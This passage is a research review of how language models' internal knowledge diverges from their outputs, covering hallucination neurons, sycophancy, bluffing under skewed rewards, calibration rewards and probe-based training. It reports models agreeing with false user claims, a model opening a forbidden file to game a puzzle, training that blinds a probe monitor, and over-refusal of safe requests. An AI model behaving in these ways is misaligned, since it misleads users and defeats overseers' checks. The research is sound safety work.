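Here $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $t$, $w_j$ is the vector that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the residual stream, and $h_t$ is the sum of what all neurons in the layer add. If a neuron has an activation of 0.3 and its vector has length 2, it adds a vector of length 0.6. If the layer's total output has length 12, the neuron's contribution is 0.05. The measure records the size of a contribution but not its direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards "Venus" and one that pushes it equally hard towards "Mercury" would have the same value.

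For each reply, the researchers averaged every neuron's contribution over the answer words and, separately, over all the other words. They trained a logistic regression to give a high score only to the answer words of false replies. The other words served as negative examples, so that the classifier would not select neurons that are active in all text. Its loss was

$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i \ln \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

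where $x_i$ is a list of contributions, $y_i$ is 1 for the answer words of a false reply and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The last term charges for every weight that isn't zero, so the classifier ends up using very few neurons. Those with positive weights are the H-neurons.

They made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about nine neurons out of 459,000. The researchers tested the classifiers on single replies to new questions, half of them answered correctly, and compared them with classifiers trained on equally many random neurons. The table gives the percentage of replies classified correctly:

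| Model | Trivia, H-neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

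The last two columns come from questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. On these questions, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than random neurons. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, so a shift in all the classifier's scores could explain this, or the neurons may not respond to invented things in that model. High accuracy for the other models may be easier to get than it looks, because a truthful reply to such a question has to decline or object, so a classifier could do well by telling refusals from answers.

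Later studies confirm that small sets of neurons can predict false answers, but they don't show that the particular neurons selected are special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two 4B Gemma models. When several neurons carry much the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out.

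*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) found even more redundancy in four models answering medical questions. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 500 random neurons from one layer predicted false answers with an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe. Choosing the neurons carefully helped only when there were fewer than about 50.

The signal also depends on the field. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers in six fields, including law, science and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 in the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the others. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even a misjudged tone in a financial news item, so some of these errors may have little in common with inventing a fact.

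### Turning the neurons up and down

The researchers behind *H-Neurons* then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models were answering. A factor of 0 switches a neuron off, 1 leaves it alone and 3 triples its contribution. They suspected that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and used four tests of it:

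- **False premises.** The model gets a question that assumes something untrue, such as that cats have feathers. It complies if it answers without objecting.
- **Misleading context.** The prompt contains a passage with false information, for instance about Marie Curie. The model complies if its answer follows the passage.
- **Pushback.** After a correct answer, the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model complies if it switches to a wrong answer.
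- **Harmful requests.** The prompt wraps a forbidden request in text designed to get past the model's safety training. The model complies if it helps.

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones. The rise was uneven. As the factor grew, for example, Gemma 3 4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often.

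This is evidence that the neurons affect behaviour as well as predicting it, but the paper reports no random control for the scaling. It compares the H-neurons with random neurons only when predicting false answers. Tripling a few other neurons might also make a model less likely to object to a false premise, since objecting is probably harder than answering. The misleading-context test is also hard to interpret, because a model that answers from the passage in its prompt is often doing what the user wants.

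Follow-up studies included random controls but measured factual errors rather than compliance. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the activity of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Vankadaru and colleagues tried several forms of steering on 16 combinations of model and dataset, and none reliably reduced false answers.

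Cavus and colleagues found that switching off nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the neurons caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. They conclude that the H-neurons have an effect beyond the random control, but the significance test they report compares the altered model only with the unaltered one.

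These results don't refute the finding on compliance, because a model might have neurons that affect whether it objects to a question and also happen to be active when it gets a fact wrong. But the results count against the stronger idea that a handful of neurons control whether a model states a fact it knows. These experiments don't show that the models knew the right answers. The H-neurons were identified using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, and it probably didn't know the answers to many of them.

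### Does over-compliance begin in pre-training?

To find out when the neurons acquired their role, *H-Neurons* applied each classifier, without retraining, to the base model. To keep the base model's answers short, the study added "Answer:" after each question and stopped generation at the end of the line. The classifiers separated true from false answers better than chance for all six base models on three sets of questions. For the two Mistral models, the AUC on trivia was above 0.86.

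They also measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's input and output weights, and ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Neurons picked at random would average 0.5. The H-neurons in Mistral Small averaged 0.97, so instruction tuning had changed them less than almost all other neurons. The averages for the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, a statistically clear difference from 0.5 but not always a large one.

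From this, the paper concludes that the neurons emerge in pre-training and that alignment largely preserves them. It attributes the neurons to next-token prediction. The claim that they emerge in pre-training is well supported, because the classifiers worked on the base models without retraining.

The evidence for the claim about over-compliance is incomplete. The researchers showed that scaling the neurons affects compliance in instruction-tuned models. In the base models, they showed that the neurons predict false answers, but they didn't scale them to test whether they also affect compliance before alignment. The neurons might respond to an unfamiliar name in both models, and alignment might change what the later layers do in response. Small changes in a neuron's own weights don't rule this out, because DPO halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text while barely changing the model's weights.

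Other evidence is mixed. Cavus and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ferrando and colleagues on directions that represent whether a model knows an entity. Mechanisms found in base models also affected the chat models' behaviour, which is closer to the causal evidence that H-neurons lack. However, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested whether models give up a correct answer when a user simply challenges it. This behaviour was largely absent in base models but present after post-training. The pushback test in *H-Neurons* uses the same kind of challenge, so at least that form of compliance probably comes from alignment, even if the neurons involved predate it.

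A direct test would be to scale the same neurons in a base model, prompted with example dialogues so that it answers questions, and to scale random neurons as a control. If compliance rose as much as in the aligned model, the case that this effect comes from pre-training would be much stronger.

### Removing a falsehood from an answer

Suppose a user asks how long a year is on Mercury, the hottest planet. A model that replies "88 days" answers the question correctly but doesn't correct the false claim that Mercury is the hottest planet. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied this situation in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English text. They presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. For example, they asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has.

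Minerva accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else. It did so for only one to four facts, depending on the wording, when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth. Minerva could therefore give the right answer for most of the facts, but usually did so only when the prompt asked for it.

Minerva went along with the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts. Davide and Collovà read its activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the vector in a middle layer would lead the model to produce. In 25 of the 29 cases, the true name was among the ten highest-ranked words in at least one layer from 19 to 29. They call these answers suppressed. The top ten is a loose threshold, since a prompt that mentions the capital of France might bring up "Paris" by association. The true name ranked first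 in only five cases.

They then removed the direction of the false name from the residual stream. If $h$ is the activation vector and $\hat v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. They did this at every token in layers 19 to 29, let the model answer again, and repeated the procedure with other directions:

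| Direction removed | Suppressed answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 11 | 22 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| The true name | 0 | 12 |
| The probe's direction | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers in the first two rows without knowing which direction had been removed. Removing the false name's direction also made three answers worse. The numbers are small, but the contrast with the controls is clear and shows that this direction helped prevent the model from giving the right answer.

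It is less clear that the intervention released hidden knowledge. Removing a name's direction seems mainly to stop the model from writing that name. When Davide and Collovà removed the true name's direction on 116 prompts that Minerva answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers, and one answer credited the Mona Lisa to an Italian artist "named Italian painter". When the false name was blocked, Minerva may simply have written the next most likely name. A useful further control would be to block the false name at the output without changing the activations. If that corrected as many answers, the true name would already have had one of the highest output scores, and the failure would be more like a misplaced threshold than concealed knowledge.

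The last row of the table is for a linear probe that Davide and Collovà trained on 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish true premises from false ones. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected none of the model's answers. They conclude that information a probe can decode does not necessarily control what the model writes.

That is true in general, but this test is weak evidence for it. The test removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61% accurate, and not at layer 10. It also measured the wrong effect. If Minerva uses this direction to detect false premises, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, so the test should have checked prompts the model had handled correctly. Strengthening the direction on prompts the model got wrong would have been another good test.

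Davide and Collovà hypothesize several causes in Minerva's training: wrong attributions are common in web text, the reward model used for alignment learned mostly from English preferences, and the safety data dealt with toxic language rather than false premises. They tested only the aligned version of one 7B model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of alignment from those of pre-training. They plan to repeat it on the base model.

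### When the activations agree with the wrong answer

A model can also know a fact in one setting while its activations contradict it in another. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three instruction-tuned models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept only the wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong, for instance by giving a different birthplace when asked separately where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue from its wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer.

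The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On questions of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, Qwen 2.5 7B 11% and Olmo 2 7B 13%. On questions that asked for a celebrity's child, the models retracted between 1.5% and 15%.

Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on other question sets and found little evidence that the models knew their answers were wrong while writing them. The probe was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but good at predicting which answers the models would retract. Yang and Jia interpret the probe's score as the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the answer it would give if asked separately.

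Steering experiments support this interpretation. Yang and Jia computed a truth direction from the same question sets, then added it to or subtracted it from the models' activations at the last token of each answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "correct" made them retract almost none. If steering only disrupted the models in a general way, the two directions would be unlikely to have opposite effects.

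However, steering made the models less confident in their answers without making them better at telling which were wrong. In one version of the experiment, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after Llama's answer to keep it writing. When steered towards "incorrect", Llama retracted 97% of its wrong answers, up from 57%, but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong, down from 83%.

The probe may also measure something simpler than belief. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers in the probe's training data, so the probe could have learned to detect text to which the tested model assigns low probability, as Gekhman and colleagues warned. Such a probe would not flag the model's own wrong answers, because the model assigns them high probability. However, Yang and Jia found that uncertainty predicted retraction much less well than the probe did, which counts against this explanation.

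If this interpretation is right, the model's activations agree with its wrong answer in many of these errors, and both conflict with what the model says in a different context. Correcting these errors requires helping the model recall what it knows when it answers. Strengthening the connection between its truth direction and its output would only make it give the wrong answer more consistently.

Agreement with a user may work differently. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports on twelve open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The same small set of attention heads was active when a model detected false statements, agreed with a user's false claim and lied on instruction. Three kinds of intervention, including activation patching, showed that these heads affect the answers. The paper concludes that an aligned model detects the user's mistake and agrees anyway,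 like the assistant that accepts Mercury as the hottest planet. This is some of the best causal evidence for a gap between what a model knows and what it says under pressure from a user. But one head can carry several signals, so the overlap doesn't prove that the signal marking the claim as false is the one that produces the agreement.

It is similarly unclear why models answer unanswerable questions even when a probe can detect that the questions have no answer. Preference training may have taught the model to give any answer rather than none. Or the habit may come from pre-training, since people who don't know an answer seldom post "I don't know" online, and the training text would contain few examples. The probe may also rely on visible clues in the questions, as Shi and colleagues' probes may have done. Testing the probe on answerable questions with similar clues would show whether it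 detects more than those clues. Steering the model along the probe's direction, with random directions as a control, would show whether the model uses that information when deciding to answer. Repeating both tests on the base model would show whether the link between the information and the decision was already missing before alignment.

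## Choosing rewards and training data that narrow the gap

Researchers can test whether training can separate what a model knows from what it says by creating the gap on purpose. They train a model that answers honestly on a reward that favours a false answer, then check whether a probe fitted before training can still read the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran such an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race*. They also worked out which rewards should keep a model honest, which matters more to a developer who wants to avoid the gap.

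### When a false answer pays better

In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, meaning an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running the function. No test can confirm the answer CORRECT, because a function may pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. The model therefore gets a fixed reward $b$ for answering CORRECT, without any check. For answering BUGGY, it gets a reward $r$ only if the counterexample works, which happens at a rate $p$.

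Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when the model answers CORRECT for a buggy function. The word describes an unsupported answer that earns a reward, and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

They trained the models with GRPO, which makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. Suppose a group of $n$ answers about a buggy function contains $k$ bluffs and $n-k$ attempts at a counterexample. The expected average reward is $(kb + (n-k)pr)/n$. Subtracting it from what each kind of answer earns gives

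$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Whichever answer has a positive value becomes more likely. The numbers of bluffs and attempts affect only the size of the push, so training favours honest attempts when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For attempting a counterexample to earn more on average than bluffing, $r$ must exceed about $1.30b$ if the model's counterexamples work 77% of the time, and about $1.52b$ if they work 66% of the time. With $p = 0.77$, $b = 0.6$ and $r = 0.621$, an attempt earns 0.48 on average, less than the 0.6 for a bluff. In a group of two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff then has an expected advantage of 0.09 and each attempt has one of −0.03. Raising $r$ to 0.97 changes these to −0.11 for a bluff and 0.04 for an attempt.

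A model may recognise that a function is buggy but fail to find an input that proves it. This reward gives no credit for recognising a bug without proof, so a less capable model will keep reporting bugs only if the reward for proof is larger.

The simple rule leaves out the functions that are correct. For these, training makes the right answer, CORRECT, more likely. Because the model chooses between the same two words for every function, this also makes CORRECT somewhat more likely for buggy functions. The correction term $\kappa$ (kappa) measures the size of this effect relative to the effect of training on the buggy functions themselves, and the condition for honesty to rise at a given training step becomes $\tilde p r/b > 1 + \kappa$. Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted toward functions for which the model still gives both answers.

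The spillover fades during training. When every answer in a group is the same and earns the same reward, none scores above the group's average, so GRPO doesn't update the model on that group. Once the model calls nearly every correct function CORRECT, those functions no longer affect training, and the simple rule applies.

The threshold depends on the version of GRPO. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract only the group's average, while the standard algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that adding this division would move the threshold for one of their models from $r = 1.30b$ to $r = b$.

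### Seven tests of the rule

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model reads facts and rules and answers DERIVABLE if a goal follows from them or UNDERIVABLE if it doesn't. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that follows from the facts and rules. A program can check both, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of $b$ for DERIVABLE without a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable answer in the code task. They made each underivable problem by changing one item in one rule of a derivable problem, so the two have the same length and number of rules.

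A third task uses school mathematics and lets the model answer "I don't know", which earns the safe reward. The dishonest outcome is a model that gives this answer to problems it could solve.

Honesty is the share of underivable problems or buggy functions that the model labels correctly, or the share of mathematics problems that it tries to answer. A run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the end and collapses if it is at most 20%. The table shows the nearest values of $pr/b$ on either side of the change, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning:

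| Task and starting model | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same model, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same model, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
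| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A sharpened model has already had a round of training that rewards only answers with valid support. All the starting models were instruction-tuned rather than base models.

No run above 1 collapsed, so the rule is a good guide to which rewards are safe, although the code results narrow the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2. The rule is less reliable just below 1, where it predicted collapse but some runs survived.

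Bottman and Oblomkov attribute these survivals to a rise in $p$ during training. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the attempts improve. As they do, $pr/b$ may pass 1 before bluffs crowd them out, which is the race in the paper's title.

They tested the explanation with a control they call a lottery, which rewards honest attempts at random. Its average reward matches the checker's at the start, but it gives the model no reason to produce better attempts. At $pr/b = 0.95$ on the easier Datalog task, honesty fell and then recovered in all four runs with the checker, ending at 68% to 85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or below. In the runs with the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised $pr/b$ to about 1.07.

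A recorded forecast also supports the explanation. Before running the harder Datalog task at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, but predicted that it would stay more honest than the lottery runs. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended at 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

### Early losses and overpayment

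Honesty can fall at first even under a reward that eventually preserves it, because $\kappa$ is largest at the start. On the easier Datalog task, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to at least 94%. The drop was much larger on code, where Qwen's recognition of buggy functions at a ratio of 1.25 fell from 66% to zero and had recovered only to 39% after 100 steps. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the reward eliminated honesty.

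Training on only buggy functions eliminated the drop. After ten steps, Qwen labelled 92% of buggy functions as buggy, compared with 26% when training also included correct functions. But training no longer rewarded the answer CORRECT, and by step 30 the model called every correct function buggy.

Too large a payment for counterexamples does similar damage. Measurements of how updates on one kind of function affect the other put the ceiling for both code models at a ratio of about 2.2. The share of correct functions that each model called correct was:

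| Model | Before training | After 100 steps at a ratio of 2 | After 100 steps at a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models caught 93% and 87% of the bugs, more than before, so measuring honesty only on buggy functions would have shown an improvement. A reward meant to close the gap needs testing on questions where the answer it favours is wrong.

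These results suggest that developers should start with a large reward for checked answers, which raises the success rate and lets $\kappa$ fade, and then reduce it once the improved model satisfies the rule at the lower reward. On the harder Datalog task, sharpening raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77. With a reward of $1.39b$ for checked answers, which is too low for the original model, the sharpened model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78% to 82%. The original model fell to between 4% and 15% with the same reward.

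The sharpened model trained for 200 extra steps, and the original model's runs were still improving when they ended, so some of the advantage may come from longer training. The schedule is also unnecessary where a program can check both answers. The Datalog models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout sharpening, when unsupported claims earned no reward.

### What a probe reads after the collapse

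Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models still represented the truth. They fitted a linear probe to the easier Datalog task's starting model, before reinforcement learning, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. The probe still separated derivable from underivable problems, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, although the models now called almost every problem DERIVABLE.

The researchers did not refit the probe to the trained models, so its success is strong evidence that the original distinction survived training. The matched pairs of problems also leave few visible clues for a probe to use.

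However, the probe's scores had shifted. At its original cut-off, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, much as the models did. In the runs that ended with honest models, the probe classified problems correctly 91% to 99.6% of the time at the same cut-off.

This pattern resembles the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found. Before training, an update on one Datalog problem moved the model's preference on every other problem by nearly the same amount, as if the model had a single bias towards DERIVABLE that training could raise. The starting model also answered underivable problems correctly about 99% of the time, so the probe may have learned which answer the model leaned towards rather than whether the goal follows. Measuring the logit margin between the two answers in the collapsed models would show whether it ranks the problems as well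 as the probe does. If it does, shifting the margin by a constant could restore many of the correct answers.

Even so, this experiment is the most direct evidence covered here that a reward can create a gap between what a model knows and what it says. The models started out honest, only some rewards kept them honest, and the probe was built before the training. But the probe result comes from one 3B model on one synthetic task, under a reward designed to encourage unsupported claims. Across the study, the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, most of the thresholds in the table rely on a single run at one or both ends, and every code result comes from one run.

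### Feedback after the outcome

A program can't check most of the answers people ask for. Another remedy keeps the human judge but delays the judgement until after the outcome. The shopping assistant that learned to invent product features got its reward before the customer found out whether the product had them. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also trained assistants on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A simulated customer chooses a product, learns from a language model whether it meets their requirement, and then rates the service.

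An assistant can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't change what the simulator reports about the product. Even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

Liang and colleagues tested the resulting Llama 3 8B assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. They scored the benefit to a customer as −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

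| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the assistants apart until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings are a poor guide to honesty here. The improvement over immediate feedback didn't require a powerful simulator. When Llama 2 7B simulated outcomes for its own PPO training, the average benefit in simulated tests was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with a 70B simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

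The method requires an extra simulation for every judgement, and it needs an outcome that exposes the false claim. A shopper soon discovers that a microwave has no quick-start button, but a user who hears that Mercury is the hottest planet may never learn that this is false. A simulator could correct the user only if it had the answer, and a developer with access to the answer could grade the assistant's reply directly.

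### Rewards for confidence and for "I don't know"

Where developers do have the right answers, they can also reward a model for reporting how sure it is, instead of encouraging guesses as ordinary grading does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer followed by a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Suppose a model's chance of being right is 0.7 with "Venus" and 0.3 with "Mercury". Stating those probabilities earns 0.49 for Venus and 0.09 for Mercury on average. Claiming certainty about Venus earns only 0.40.

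The squared penalty matters because it has an upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, even if the model correctly stated 50% confidence. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a true base model, on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The table compares confidence the models stated in words. The last column averages six other tests:

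| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC of stated confidence | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty would have an error of 0.37. The model's token probabilities did separate its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.72, although they were also far too high overall. The confidence reward seems to have taught the model to put into words some of what an ordinary model's probabilities already contained. That narrows one form of the gap, between a model's output scores and its wording.

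Accuracy on the training task fell by 0.9 percentage points. In a variant for mathematics, supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about uncertainty gave the best calibration but considerably reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. A developer also needs a known answer to every training question.

A simpler scheme lets the model decline to answer. The model earns one point for being right and nothing for saying "I don't know", and it loses $\lambda$ points for being wrong. Answering then has a positive expected score if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a penalty of 1 encourages a model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. Too harsh a penalty makes the model decline even questions it could answer correctly. For the mathematics model in *Honesty Is a Race*, which was right 70.1% of the time, the penalty is predicted to become too harsh at about 2.3. The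 run that kept answering had a penalty of about 2.9, and the two that collapsed into saying "I don't know" had one of about 9.

Bottman and Oblomkov report a similar finding from *Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper by Mohamadi, Wang and Li. Models declined too many questions for a while under one penalty and then recovered, but under a harsher penalty they ended up declining every question. Such a model never states a falsehood, but there is a large gap between what it knows and what it says.

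### Pre-training on documents about AI

Before alignment training begins, developers can also change how a model predicts an AI assistant will act. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on the same general web text but varied the amount of writing about AI. They generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a choice and acts well, and made these about 1% of the training data. They then asked each base model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action, for instance when deceiving its developers would help it keep its goals.

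The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding the documents lowered this to 9%. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. Removing most existing text about AI helped less, lowering the rate on the first set of questions to 31%.

The difference persisted after both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. This fits the formula for preference training, in which reversing a stronger initial preference requires a larger reward.

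Each training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and average performance on seven capability tests fell by up to 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so trying the method can take much less compute.

Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure which action a model chooses, but did not test whether its answers reflect what it knows. A model that expects assistants to be honest might be more willing to tell a user that Venus is hotter than Mercury. To test this directly, researchers could include a user's wrong opinion in the prompt and compare both models' answers with the output of a truth probe.

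### Training on internal signals

If researchers can read a useful signal inside a model, they can include it in the training objective. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on several unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy.

The open model OLMo 3 7B becomes much more likely during DPO to abandon an answer when a user says it is wrong. The cause is hard to find in the training data. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. However, a large Qwen model wrote most of the preferred replies and a small one wrote most of the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Training may therefore have passed on this difference even though individual replies didn't show it. Removing 30,000 suspicious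 pairs reduced the effect only slightly.

Fel and colleagues instead found a direction associated with sycophancy in the model from before DPO. During DPO, they penalised the model when its preference between two replies depended on that direction. The quantity they squared and penalised is

$$\nu = \langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle$$

where $z$ is the activation vector, $v$ is the direction and $s$ is the model's preference for one reply over the other. The first factor measures how much the preference changes when the activation moves along the direction, and the second how far the activation already lies along it. If the preference rises by 0.5 per unit and the activation is 2 units along the direction, $\nu$ is 1. A model can represent sycophancy without penalty if its preference ignores it.

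This method kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and improved scores on six benchmarks about as much as ordinary DPO did. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several similar penalties failed, so the choice of formula matters. The sycophancy test counts every change of answer as sycophancy, so a model that refused all corrections would get a perfect score even when the user was right.

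Training a model on a probe's score can make the probe unreliable. The model can lower its score for cheating by no longer cheating, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. Fel and colleagues distinguished between these outcomes using a number puzzle that Qwen3.5-9B could solve honestly or by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary GRPO led the model to open the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated file opening, and honest solutions rose to at least 96%.

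In one version, they treated the score as a fixed number, so training could lower it only by making different actions more likely. In another, they let training adjust the weights to lower the score of the same action. Both versions stopped the cheating. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, in the second version, but stayed at 87% to 90% in the first. A new probe reached 97% to 98% accuracy in either case, so the information was still there in a different form.

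Training models to avoid harmful answers had the same effect. Fifty updates through a probe lowered its AUC from 0.87 to about 0.6. After 400 updates on Mistral 7B, the AUC was 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Rewards that used the probe's score as a fixed number kept the AUC at about 0.84. They also reduced harmful answers more, but the trained models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, the replies turned into moralising passages and repeated refusals.

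A new linear probe may not always detect a concept that the model still encodes. In experiments with image models and small artificial networks, repeatedly removing a concept's current direction sometimes changed the encoding so that only a nonlinear classifier could read it.

Fel and colleagues did not train a language model to follow a truth probe. To narrow the gap that way, a developer would first need a probe that doesn't confuse truth with obedience, or training could reward the answers it should correct. The developer would also need to measure the result with probes and questions not used in training, since a change in the activations alone could raise the score on the training probe. Fel and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether probes remain as readable after training at the scale of frontier models.
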